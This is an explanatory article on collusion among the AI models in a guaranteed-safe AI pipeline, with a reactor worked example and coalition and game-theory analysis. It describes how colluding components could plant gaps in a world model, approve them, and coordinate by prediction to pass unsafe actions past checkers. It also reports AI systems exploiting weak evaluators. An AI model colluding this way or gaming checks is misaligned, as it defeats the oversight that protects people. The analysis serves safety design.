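# Collusion among AI components of a guaranteed-safe pipeline

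## What a guaranteed-safe pipeline is and what collusion in it means

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system may act only when a mathematical argument shows that its behaviour keeps the risk of specified harms below a stated bound. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the definition. Such a system has three core components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

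A guaranteed-safe pipeline is the whole process from the first draft of the world model to the moment an action goes ahead or is stopped. Its proponents expect AI models, meaning trained neural networks such as language models, to write much of the world model, help draft the specification, search for the proofs and review one another's output. The pipeline is meant to get safe behaviour from an AI model that nobody fully trusts, but it would rely on several more such models to do so. If those models coordinated, they might let through an action that the pipeline is supposed to stop.

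### What the guarantee covers

For example, a controller might set the coolant schedule of a chemical reactor for the coming day. The specification could require the temperature to stay below 400 K for 24 hours with probability at least 0.999999. That allows at most one failure per million days, or about one every 2,700 years for a plant that runs every day.

Testing the controller could not establish that figure. Even if it never failed during testing, an engineer would need about three million days of trials, or over 8,000 years, to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in a million. Simulated days are faster to run, but a simulator is already a world model, and someone would have to judge whether to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues add a concern specific to AI, that a system able to tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

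Under their Definition 3.1, a guaranteed-safe system carries a quantitative guarantee that satisfies three conditions. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier shows, by a proof, a probability bound or something comparable, that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The world model covers every potential future effect that matters to the specification, and any simplifications in it are conservative. For the reactor, the world model must therefore cover failing pumps, fouled cooling pipes and an operator who opens the wrong valve.

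An appendix restates the definition with four mathematical objects: a policy π, a world model *m*, a specification ψ and a verifier *V*. The policy turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if *V*(π, *m*) lies in a permissible set. For the reactor, the number could be the lowest probability, across everything the world model allows, that the temperature stays below 400 K all day. The permissible set would then run from 0.999999 to 1.

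A set of distributions is needed because there are two kinds of ignorance to represent. Engineers may have good statistics on how the purity of the feedstock varies, which a single distribution captures. But they may have only a range, with no sensible odds, for how fast the cooling pipes will foul this month. This second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, and the guarantee has to hold across the whole range.

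The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and errors in that model can greatly weaken it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For the reactor, with one-minute steps over a day (*n* = 1,440) and an ε of one in a million, the bound is about 0.9986. That allows for about one unsafe day in 700, compared with the one in a million stated in the plant's certificate.

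### Levels for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues separately rank types of world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each type would provide if it worked.

World models range from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 has no world model, and Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to human-made ones. At Level 3, human domain experts fully audit the causal models, which machine learning may have produced. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. Level 5 replaces the world model with a proof that the specification holds in every possible world. Such a proof is hopeless for a reactor because water would not cool it in some possible worlds. A system can mix levels, for example by using strict models of a reactor's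 pumps and looser models of its operators.

Specifications run from Level 0 to Level 7. Level 0 has no specification, Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, and Level 2 uses rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets. Level 3 is a narrow, formal specification written by hand, such as the reactor's temperature limit. At Level 4, neural networks may define the hard concepts in a logical formula. At Level 5, an AI system synthesises the specification from parts that humans have audited. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand, and Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

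The scale for verifiers goes up to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated attacks that look at the system's internal states. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, but they give little assurance after a finite run. Only Levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Level 8 adds a known rate of coverage, Level 9 adds a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. If there is a formal proof, Level 9 is enough, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof.

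These rankings depend little on who or what built a component. AI models may do most of the work on both a Level 3 world model and a Level 5 specification, with human audit as the safeguard. A pipeline can therefore score well on all three scales and still depend on AI models at most points.

### One schedule's way through the pipeline

Follow a single action, tomorrow's coolant schedule.

An AI model first builds the world model. It reads the plant's drawings, sensor logs and the published chemistry, and writes a program that predicts temperatures from coolant flows. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first plan for such a pipeline at national scale, lists similar tasks: extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets and design files, extracting mathematical models from scientific papers, and updating those models with measurements.

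People and AI models share the job of formalising the specification. An AI model can suggest a specification, criticise someone else's, or generate cases where two candidates disagree. For example, one draft for the reactor might limit the average temperature in the vessel, and another might limit the temperature at its hottest point. An AI model could usefully find a schedule that passes the first draft and fails the second. People then choose which specification to use.

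The proof searcher, another AI model, looks for a schedule and a certificate, a mathematical object it submits for checking. One kind of certificate assigns a score to every state of the reactor. Suppose the score is never negative, starts at 1, is at least 1,000,000 wherever the temperature has reached 400 K, and under the proposed schedule never rises on average from one step to the next. Then the chance of ever reaching 400 K is at most one in a million. Finding such a score may take great ingenuity, but checking that a given score has these properties is routine by comparison. The check uses averages supplied by the world model.

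A proof checker, a fixed program that applies mechanical rules, then accepts or rejects the certificate. If the checker is sound, it never accepts a proof of a false statement, however clever or dishonest the proof searcher is. It cannot check whether the real reactor behaves like the modelled one, so human auditors must judge that. Because there is far more to read than they can manage, AI models called auxiliary checkers also review what the proof checker cannot.

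If everything passes, the schedule runs. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring during operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate, a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the plant to a safe state, and approval for a limited period. The reactor's approval is limited to 24 hours, so the next day's schedule needs a new certificate.

The 2024 paper credits this division of work to Drexler's 2023 open agency model, which separates specification, problem-solving and the checking of solutions. The origin of the AI models matters more for collusion. In Dalrymple's plan, they all start as copies of one pretrained frontier model, and developers then fine-tune them for different jobs. The copies that write world models stay at roughly human level, while the proof searcher may be strongly superhuman.

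### The ARIA programme, 2024 to 2026

That plan was the founding thesis of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the thesis in February 2024. It centred on a "gatekeeper", made up of AI models and a formally verified proof checker, that would let an autonomous system operate only within agreed safety limits. Humans would audit every change to the world model and the specification. Separate strands of the programme were to build languages and tools, build the specialised AI models, and try the result on practical problems. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications such as flexible power grids, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

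ARIA ended the machine-learning strand in 2025. It had invited applications, until 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to host the strand, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in an interview of 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, he now thought many of the necessary capabilities would arrive without a dedicated team, and he considered it more likely than not that no applicant would have won. ARIA moved the money into the tools. It later dropped the planned second round of industrial applications in favour of cybersecurity. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director.

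In May 2026, Ammann set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, which treats timely international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely than it had seemed and aims to make society more resilient instead. Ammann expects "fleets of AI agents" to produce formally verified work at a speed and scale that no human team could match. ARIA's subsequent call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), rests on the bet that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a proof checker can check the work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, once took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. By October 2026, the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed eight funded cybersecurity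 projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

The line about trust holds for proof search, but less obviously for the rest. Ammann acknowledges that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The AI agents need not be "blindly trusted", but how useful they are still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The thesis also aims for a small human team to audit a much larger fleet, using tools that surface edge cases and direct attention to where it is most needed. AI models would probably run those tools, and would then influence which parts of the work humans look at. The pivot also changed which models are involved. The 2024 plan had one secure institution fine-tuning its own models, whereas applicants in 2026 could use "whatever AI and tooling" they could get, in the words of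 Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026).

Other researchers have narrowed the problem so that less needs modelling. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the guaranteed-safe framework to the requests that an AI agent sends to software tools. A proof must pass before the operation runs, and the world model covers only what the contract mentions. *Containment Verification* (2026) relies even less on the AI model behaving well. Its proofs concern the software between the AI model and the outside world, and they assume that the model might return any action. This protects against the AI model that acts, but not against one that helped to write the specification. The reactor example, with its messy physics, remains closer to the ambition of 2024 than to anything that ARIA funds at the end of 2026, but it shows the difficulty at full scale.

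### Collusion and its look-alikes

Researchers do not agree on a definition of collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the collaboration must be secret, get around the rules or aims of the system's designer, and benefit the colluders at the expense of others. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), drawing on Foxabbott and colleagues, summarises a common definition in earlier work as a combination of secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at a victim's expense.

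Most of these conditions do not matter for a guaranteed-safe pipeline. An overheating reactor is just as dangerous whether or not the AI models gained anything by it or exchanged a message first. Collusion here means that two or more components act together to pass something the pipeline exists to stop, and the components that take part form a coalition. The proof checker cannot belong to a coalition because it is a fixed program that cannot coordinate with other components, although a bug in it might let a false proof through.

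Now suppose that in the nineteenth hour the reactor passes 400 K. The records show that the world model omitted a side reaction which gives off heat above 390 K. The auxiliary checker approved the world model, the proof searcher found a schedule that holds the vessel at 392 K for most of the afternoon, and the proof checker accepted a perfectly valid certificate. At least three different histories fit these records:

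- **One component cheated alone.** The AI model that wrote the world model knew of the side reaction and left it out. The auxiliary checker looked for omissions in good faith and missed this one.
- **The components shared an honest mistake.** Both AI models had learned their chemistry from the same literature, which does not mention the side reaction. Neither was hiding anything.
- **The components colluded.** The world-modelling AI model left the side reaction out, and the auxiliary checker recognised the omission and approved it anyway, each counting on the other to do its part.

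These cases differ in what kind of replacement for the auxiliary checker would prevent the accident. If one component cheated alone, a more careful checker may be enough. If the components shared a mistake, even an honest and careful checker would miss it if it had learned from the same books, so the new checker has to know different chemistry. If the components colluded, an honest checker with the same knowledge as the old one would be enough, because the old one had already seen the problem. A designer who misdiagnoses the accident will choose the wrong remedy, and the records of a single run may not show which diagnosis is correct.

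Some cases are mixed. A proof searcher under pressure to raise the plant's output will tend to find gaps in the world model, because a schedule that looks safe only because of a gap still gets a certificate. This takes an honest mistake in the world model and a strong optimiser, but no coordination between components. Similarly, if developers reward the world-modelling AI model and the auxiliary checker whenever a profitable schedule passes, each may become lenient in a way that suits the other, without any messages or real plan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that intent may be hard to ascribe to simpler AI systems, and that the line between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, may break down for AI agents. A more workable test is whether one component's leniency depends on what it expects of the other. If it does, that is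 collusion, regardless of the components' internal processes. If each would have been just as lenient alone, the failure is only correlated, meaning that the components fail on the same cases more often than chance predicts.

Redundancy offers less protection when components' failures are correlated or when the components collude. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components which each fail at most once in *n* cases fail together at most once in *n*² cases, provided the failures are independent. Two reviewers of the reactor's world model who each miss one dangerous omission in a thousand would, on that assumption, both miss one in a million. If the second reviewer misses whatever the first one misses, the figure goes back to one in a thousand. If the two collude, even that figure no longer applies, because it measures how often they overlook an omission, not how often they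 would choose to let one through.

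## Which components must fail together for an unsafe action to pass

A guaranteed-safe pipeline lets an action through if and only if the proof checker accepts a certificate that the action meets the safety specification in the world model. The checker receives no information about the real plant, who wrote the world model, or why the proof searcher chose this action over another.

### Four routes to a false guarantee

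Suppose the checker accepts a certificate for tomorrow's coolant schedule. The reactor will be safe if four further things are true:

1. The checker is sound, so the statement it accepted is true.
2. The statement is the intended one, that this schedule meets the specification in the world model.
3. The world model is right about this schedule, meaning that it allows for whatever would really happen in the plant.
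4. The specification rules out the harm in question.

If all four hold, the only remaining danger is the one-in-a-million chance that the specification allows. Beyond that, a harmful action can pass only if at least one of the four is false, so there are four routes to a false guarantee. This assumes that the plant runs the schedule the certificate describes. Ordinary access controls have to prevent anyone from bypassing the pipeline by swapping schedules after approval.

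The third condition concerns only the chosen schedule. A world model's errors about schedules that nobody runs do no harm, but a model that is right about nearly every schedule can still be wrong about the one that is run.

A permissive specification and a wrong formal statement are different faults, though they are easy to confuse. If the specification limits the average temperature in the vessel when the danger lies at the hottest point, the specification itself permits the harm, and anyone who reads it can see that it limits only the average. The formal statement is wrong if, for example, people approve a limit lasting 24 hours but the statement covers 24 steps of a world model that moves in one-minute steps. The certificate is then a valid proof, but it covers only the next 24 minutes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI work in formal mathematics, makes the general point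 that when a proof assistant, the software in which mathematicians write and check formal proofs, accepts a proof, this shows that the proof fits its encoded statement but leaves open whether the encoding is faithful.

Mathematicians have some data on how often encodings go wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Human experts review every contribution, yet contributors have since fixed 291 statements that did not express the intended meaning. An audit of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three made a weaker claim than intended. Only the last kind is dangerous in a guaranteed-safe pipeline, because a weakened statement can let unsafe actions through, while an unprovable one blocks safe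 actions. Even a weakened statement can be harmless. One problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős entered the collection with an unintended extra assumption, but an AI system's proof never used it.

Three weakened statements in 100 would be an alarming rate for a plant that aims for one failure in a million days. That rate might not apply directly, because the plant could reuse one carefully studied statement every day and change only the schedule. But a mistake in that statement would then undermine every certificate the plant issued.

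### Coalitions and what each can pass

For now, we assume that the proof checker is sound, although real ones have had bugs. The other three routes then involve three AI models: the builder of the world model, the drafter of the specification, and the formaliser, which writes the exact statement that the certificate must prove. The auxiliary checker reviews the work of all three.

The table shows which coalitions can deliberately pass a harmful action. It assumes that components outside the coalition make no mistakes, that no component in the coalition can edit another component's work, and that human auditors notice only what the auxiliary checker points out.

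| Coalition | Auxiliary checker stays honest | Auxiliary checker joins |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher alone | Fails. With correct inputs, only safe actions have valid certificates. | Still fails. There is no flaw for the auxiliary checker to overlook. |
| Builder, drafter or formaliser alone | Fails. The auxiliary checker reports the flaw. | May succeed, if the honest searcher happens to choose an action that the flaw affects. |
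| Searcher and builder | Fails. The auxiliary checker reports the omission from the world model. | Succeeds. The builder leaves a gap and the searcher picks an action that falls in it. |
| Searcher and drafter | Fails. The auxiliary checker reports the loophole. | Succeeds if people adopt the draft. The action is harmful but permitted. |
| Searcher and formaliser | Fails. The auxiliary checker compares the statement with the approved specification. | Succeeds. The certificate proves something weaker than people believe. |
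| Searcher, builder, drafter and formaliser | Fails. The auxiliary checker reports every flaw. | Succeeds by any of the three routes. |

The first row is the reason to build such a pipeline, but it holds only if the searcher cannot change its inputs. In *Formal Conjectures*, the evaluators use separate tools and manual inspection as well as the proof checker, because an AI model might otherwise alter the surrounding definitions so that the checker accepts a proof of something else. A searcher with that kind of access is in effect its own formaliser, so it belongs in the fifth row.

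The middle column looks reassuring only because it assumes the auxiliary checker never misses anything. Suppose the checker overlooks one planted omission in 100, and the builder may submit a new draft after each rejection. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 flawed drafts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The builder and searcher then have a good chance of getting an unsafe action through without the auxiliary checker's help. Limiting resubmissions would help, and so would treating a serious omission as evidence about the builder's trustworthiness instead of as an error to correct.

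The assumption that components outside the colluding group make no mistakes matters even more. If the world model has an unintentional gap that the auxiliary checker missed, the searcher alone can get an unsafe action through, even if it isn't hostile.

### The reactor with a missing reaction

In the accident where the world model omits a side reaction that gives off heat above 390 K, the schedule brings the vessel to 392 K at 13:30 and is meant to hold it there through the afternoon and evening. The schedule sets the coolant flow in advance, at exactly the rate needed to remove the heat the world model predicts.

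Suppose that the side reaction really warms the vessel by a third of a kelvin per hour for each kelvin above 390. Write *x* for the number of kelvins above 390 and *t* for the hours since 13:30. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*/3, so *x*(*t*) = 2e^(*t*/3).

The vessel starts 2 K above 390 K and becomes dangerous at 10 K above. The rise takes 3 ln 5 hours, or about 4.8 hours, so the temperature passes 400 K at around 18:20. In the world model, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, so the vessel stays at 392 K all evening.

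The certificate's score is supposed never to rise on average, but in the real vessel it rises as the temperature drifts upwards. The proof checker does not detect this rise because it takes its averages from the world model, which has no drift. A second proof checker, written by different people in a different language, would use the same averages and reach the same result.

A schedule that held the vessel at 388 K would also have earned a certificate, and it would have been safe, because the side reaction does not start below 390 K. If a hotter vessel makes more product, a searcher that tries to raise output will choose 392 K instead, and will go higher still if the certificate allows it. Raising output therefore leads the searcher into the gap in the world model, even if it has no information about the side reaction.

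### Why average error rates mislead

The bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)^*n*, can make a slightly inaccurate world model look tolerable. With an error rate of ε = 10^−6 per step and *n* = 1,000 steps, the bound is about 0.999. That figure is correct if ε is the error rate on the steps the chosen policy will actually take.

An engineer would probably estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with plant records, and nearly all of those records might come from operation below 390 K. On the schedule that holds the vessel at 392 K, the model is wrong at every step after 13:30. The formula still applies, but ε is 1 for those steps, so the bound gives no assurance. The engineer's estimate doesn't apply here because the searcher chose a schedule unlike those in the records.

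A second calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the world model is wrong about one schedule in 10,000, in the sense that the schedule is unsafe but can still earn a certificate. Someone who picks a single schedule at random runs a risk of one in 10,000. A searcher that examines 50,000 independent candidates meets at least one such schedule with probability

1 − (1 − 10^−4)^50,000 ≈ 1 − e^−5 ≈ 0.993.

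The search encounters five errors on average. To bring the probability of encountering any below 1%, the builder would have to reduce the error rate to about one schedule in five million, or lower for a larger search.

The searcher may find an unsafe schedule with a false certificate without choosing it. If nearly all the 50,000 candidates are safe and the searcher picks at random among those with certificates, the risk stays close to one in 10,000. But suppose the operator demands high output, and only 20 safe candidates reach the target, along with the five falsely certified ones. A random pick among those 25 is unsafe one time in five. If the searcher ranks candidates by output and the falsely certified ones rank highest, it will choose an unsafe schedule whenever it finds one, and the risk is the full 0.993.

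The calculation also assumes independence, which real searches lack. A searcher usually improves a schedule in small steps, and neighbouring schedules tend to share the same flaw. If flaws cluster, a random sample of a given size is less likely to include any of them. But a search for high output isn't random, and it may move towards the cluster. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

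Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this problem with an early version of Dalrymple's plan. He remarked that anything capable of finding the desired policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". The search itself creates this pressure, even if the searcher is not hostile.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes part of this. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. If the available policies include a continuous range, every world model that does not order them exactly as reality does is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good. This holds even if the choice is restricted to nearly optimal policies. But the theorem covers only systems with finitely many states and actions, the two policies may differ by a negligible amount, and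 the proof does not show that a search would find them. The theorem also concerns how two schedules rank, whereas a pipeline checks whether a schedule stays under a threshold.

The paper's second main result is more useful to a designer because it limits how large a reversal can be, based on δ, the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any state and action. The limit grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon, from 100δ at 10 steps to 10,000δ at 100 steps. Because δ is a maximum and not an average, the limit holds for whatever states and actions the searcher explores. However, it is hard to show that δ is small for conditions in which the plant has never run. As δ approaches 1, the result guarantees little for plans longer than one step.

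World models that return sets of possibilities can avoid the problem with averages. If the set for every schedule includes what would really happen, no search can produce a false guarantee in this way, however many candidates it examines. Dalrymple and colleagues require conservative simplifications, which is close to this condition. But a set wide enough to allow for unknown reactions above 390 K might make it impossible to prove any schedule above 390 K safe. The operator would lose some output, which seems acceptable when the chemistry is unknown.

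The operator can also reduce the pressure directly. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimisation gains nothing. The reactor's safety specification already works this way, because any schedule that reaches 0.999999 satisfies it. The remaining pressure comes from the demand for output, and a cap on output would relieve it.

Searches do find flaws that nobody planted. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs and a fixed evaluator, usually written by the human user, to score the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon". The system sometimes exploited weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the problem, for instance when a condition had to hold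 everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at separate points. Similarly, if the reactor's world model reported the temperature only once a minute, a search could find a schedule whose temperature peaks fall between reports.

Proofs show a similar pattern. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI research agent on 700 of Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Human graders judged 63 of the solutions technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had in mind. The other 50 answered flawed or misread versions, often trivially. Those 50 came from about 7% of the problems attempted but made up 79% of the correct solutions, because the agent was much more likely to solve a problem that an error had made easy. Most misreadings arose because the team had not told the agent which definitions the database uses.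 In one case the database had copied Erdős's text accurately, but his own wording was at fault. The solutions were written in ordinary language, but Feng and colleagues note that formal verification would not have helped.

The effect is not inevitable. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, warns that wrongly formalised conjectures are probably easier to settle than correctly formalised ones. But it cites an earlier project in which an AI system resolved 44 conjectures about integer sequences, and human reviewers found no faulty formalisations among them. An AI model had selected that project's 500 conjectures from 2,649, partly for being non-trivial, which may have removed many of the faulty ones before the search began.

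### Planted flaws and found flaws

Wang and colleagues distinguish failures that arise without an attacker from deliberate manipulation, because investigators need the distinction to attribute a failure to its cause. In a guaranteed-safe pipeline, the distinction also affects prevention, since measures that work against an accidental gap in the world model may do little against one that a colluding builder planted.

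The searcher needs only two things to find an honest flaw: the world model, which it has to read anyway, and some reason to favour actions that the model is too optimistic about. Isolating the searcher from the builder would therefore make no difference, but searching less would make a flaw harder to find. With 50 candidate schedules instead of 50,000, the chance of meeting a flaw that affects one schedule in 10,000 falls from 99.3% to about 0.5%.

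Designers can also use the search as an audit. *Formal Conjectures* describes regularly running automated provers over the whole collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs, and reports that inspecting the results mostly turns up faulty formalisations. The reactor's engineers could likewise ask a searcher for unusually productive schedules and have chemists examine them before any of them runs. This works well against accidental flaws because the audit and the real search tend to reach the same gaps. Testing the chosen schedule against a second world model can also help if that model does not share the gap.

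Some unintentional flaws will go undetected until the plant is running. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes using live observations to estimate the error in a learned world model's predictions, then adjusting the safety estimate to match. The reactor vessel would be half a kelvin hotter than predicted after about 40 minutes. If a monitor raised the alarm at that point, the backup controller would have more than four hours to cool the vessel. If the side reaction were 20 times as fast, the controller would have about 12 minutes.

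A colluding builder can make all these remedies less effective. It can choose a gap where the harm develops too fast for the monitor, whereas honest mistakes affect slow and fast reactions alike. It can also make the gap so narrow that the world model is wrong about, say, only one schedule in a trillion. An audit of 50,000 random candidates would find that schedule with a probability of about one in 20 million, but a searcher that knows the schedule can go straight to it. Reducing the number of candidates does not stop such a searcher. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case, a neural network with a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A world model written as a readable program leaves fewer places to hide a gap, though a program that describes an entire chemical plant would still be very long.

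A narrow gap is useless to the builder unless the searcher knows where to look, which requires a message, a prior agreement, or some way for the two to arrive at the same choice independently. If designers can prevent all of these, the builder has to leave a gap wide enough for an honest searcher to find by accident. An auditor with the same search budget would then have about the same chance of finding it, provided that someone examining the schedule can recognise the danger.

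## Whether separately run models would coordinate

The components of a guaranteed-safe pipeline run separately, and nobody asks them to help one another deceive anyone. Researchers have argued for years, mostly from first principles, about whether capable AI models would do so anyway. More recently they have also run experiments, and a real incident occurred in July 2026.

### Drexler's conditions

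Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that "collusion is fragile and easily disrupted". He was rejecting the view that any group of AI systems cleverer than people will act as one, so that having some of them check the others adds no safety. He restated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists six conditions that help collusion and six opposite conditions that hinder it. The last column of the table compares these conditions with the pipeline that Dalrymple planned in 2024.

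| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | The 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Three can be enough: the searcher, the auxiliary checker and whichever component wrote the flawed input |
| Defectors | Partial collusion suffices | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Depends on whether one objection stops an action |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned for different jobs |
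| Communication | Free between any pair | A few limited channels | Components read one another's work |
| Decisions | Repeated, with observable actions | Single moves, hard to observe | A new certificate every day |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows all of the above | Actors lack strategically relevant facts | Published papers describe the design |

The 2024 plan does rather badly by this count. But Drexler argues that a designer can choose the conditions that hinder collusion, and that good engineering often calls for them anyway. Someone who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems for proposals and have a varied group of critics review them, any one of which might disrupt a deception. Fixed models that start each problem with no memory of earlier ones give more stable results, and they also have no shared history. Training a component only on what its task requires saves effort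 and gives it less information about its general circumstances.

Some of this is harder in a proof pipeline than in the question-answering systems Drexler had in mind. An auxiliary checker that knows less chemistry than the builder will miss the builder's omissions. The searcher has to read the whole world model because its proofs are about that model.

Drexler also argues that the claim he attacks covers every possible arrangement of AI systems, so a single arrangement that resists collusion refutes it, even if other arrangements don't. That seems right, but it is of limited help to an engineer, who needs to know whether one particular pipeline resists collusion.

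Copies of one model are the obvious difficulty, because they may have no reason to betray each other and nobody has a reliable way to make them treat each other as strangers. Drexler proposes counting several copies as one source of information wherever that matters. He adds that some limits work even on copies, because copies that can't exchange new information can't coordinate on anything that depends on it.

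### Cooperation by prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it rash to suppose that designers could get twenty systems to betray one another if the systems were all much more capable than the designers and all better off cooperating. The systems may not even need to talk. Each can model the range of systems that the others might be, estimate how likely those are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. People cannot join such an arrangement, because they cannot model the AI systems well enough to know which to trust.

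Systems with different goals could still collude. Unless their goals are exact opposites, there is probably some bargain that each prefers to being caught and shut down.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not generalities about smart entities. He also doubts that the components would bargain with one another, since a system can do a task superhumanly well without having any goal beyond that task. He argues that if they did reason about one another as Yudkowsky describes, the components of a well-designed pipeline would correctly infer that some of the others are adversarial judges quite unlike themselves, and that collusion is not worth the risk.

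Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either way. He allowed that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how such systems could be used to prevent a catastrophe from stronger ones a few months later. That question is serious for a plan to protect the whole world, but matters less for producing a safe coolant schedule, for which relatively weak systems may be enough. However, the proof searcher in Dalrymple's plan may be far above human level.

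Dalrymple takes a position between the two. He agrees with Drexler that a designer can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble. For two AI systems in an unconstrained setting, such as a debate before a judge, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more capable. He also thinks it is important to give AI models narrow jobs inside algorithms that stay correct whatever the models suggest. In his view, a model that only helps a solver find tighter numerical bounds has a very poor channel for colluding with other systems.

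### A game of joining or reporting

A small game shows what these three disagree about. A component can join a collusion or report it. If it joins and all the others join too, it gains *G*. If it joins and any of the others does not, it is exposed and loses *L*. Reporting earns a reward *R*. Let *q* be the component's probability that all the others join. It joins if

*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* > *R*, which is the same as *q* > (*R* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*).

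With *G* = 10, *L* = 5 and *R* = 1, the threshold is 6/15, or 0.4. Suppose the component thinks each of the others will independently join with probability 0.9. The third column below gives the resulting *q*, and the last column gives the per-component probability at which joining would break even.

| Components in the collusion | Others who must join | Probability that all of them do | Joins? | Break-even probability per component |
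|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.900 | Yes | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.810 | Yes | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.656 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.387 | No | 0.90 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.135 | No | 0.95 |

Three components collude but ten do not, even though each of the ten is quite confident about each of the others. This is a numerical example of Drexler's first condition. A larger reward for reporting, which economists have studied for human supervisors, has a similar effect. With *R* = 3, the threshold rises to 0.53, and seven components are too many to collude.

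The game has two stable outcomes, however many components play. If everyone expects everyone else to join, *q* is 1 and joining yields 10, compared with 1 for reporting. If everyone expects the others to report, *q* is 0 and reporting is better. The outcome therefore depends on what the components expect of one another as well as on the payoffs. Yudkowsky claims that very capable systems would work out that they can all safely expect cooperation.

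Suppose that all the components are willing to join if they expect the others to, and that each independently reads the situation correctly with probability *a*. Then all *n* of them go ahead together with probability *a*^*n*. At *a* = 0.9, a pair succeeds 81% of the time and a group of ten only 35%. At *a* = 0.99, the figures are 98% and 90%. A large ensemble therefore resists collusion for longer as the models get better at predicting one another, which is roughly Dalrymple's position, but size alone does not protect it indefinitely. The designer would also have to limit the information the models can use to predict one another.

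Copies of one AI model break the assumption of independence. If the nine others all decide alike, the probability *q* that all nine join is 0.9 rather than 0.387, and joining is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. A component that is also a copy has even better evidence of what the others will do, because its own inclination to join is a sample of theirs. Ten components made from three models, with all copies of a model deciding alike, are in the same position as three components. Ten independent components are so close to the threshold that a 2.5% chance of the nine others deciding as one is enough to raise *q* to 0.4.

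The rule for combining verdicts matters at least as much as the number of components. Suppose the ten components are a builder, a searcher and eight auxiliary checkers. If any one checker can stop an action, the searcher needs the cooperation of all nine others, and *q* is 0.387. If a majority of checkers can overrule the rest, it needs only the builder and any five of the eight checkers, and *q* is about 0.90. Adding checkers under majority rule does very little to prevent collusion.

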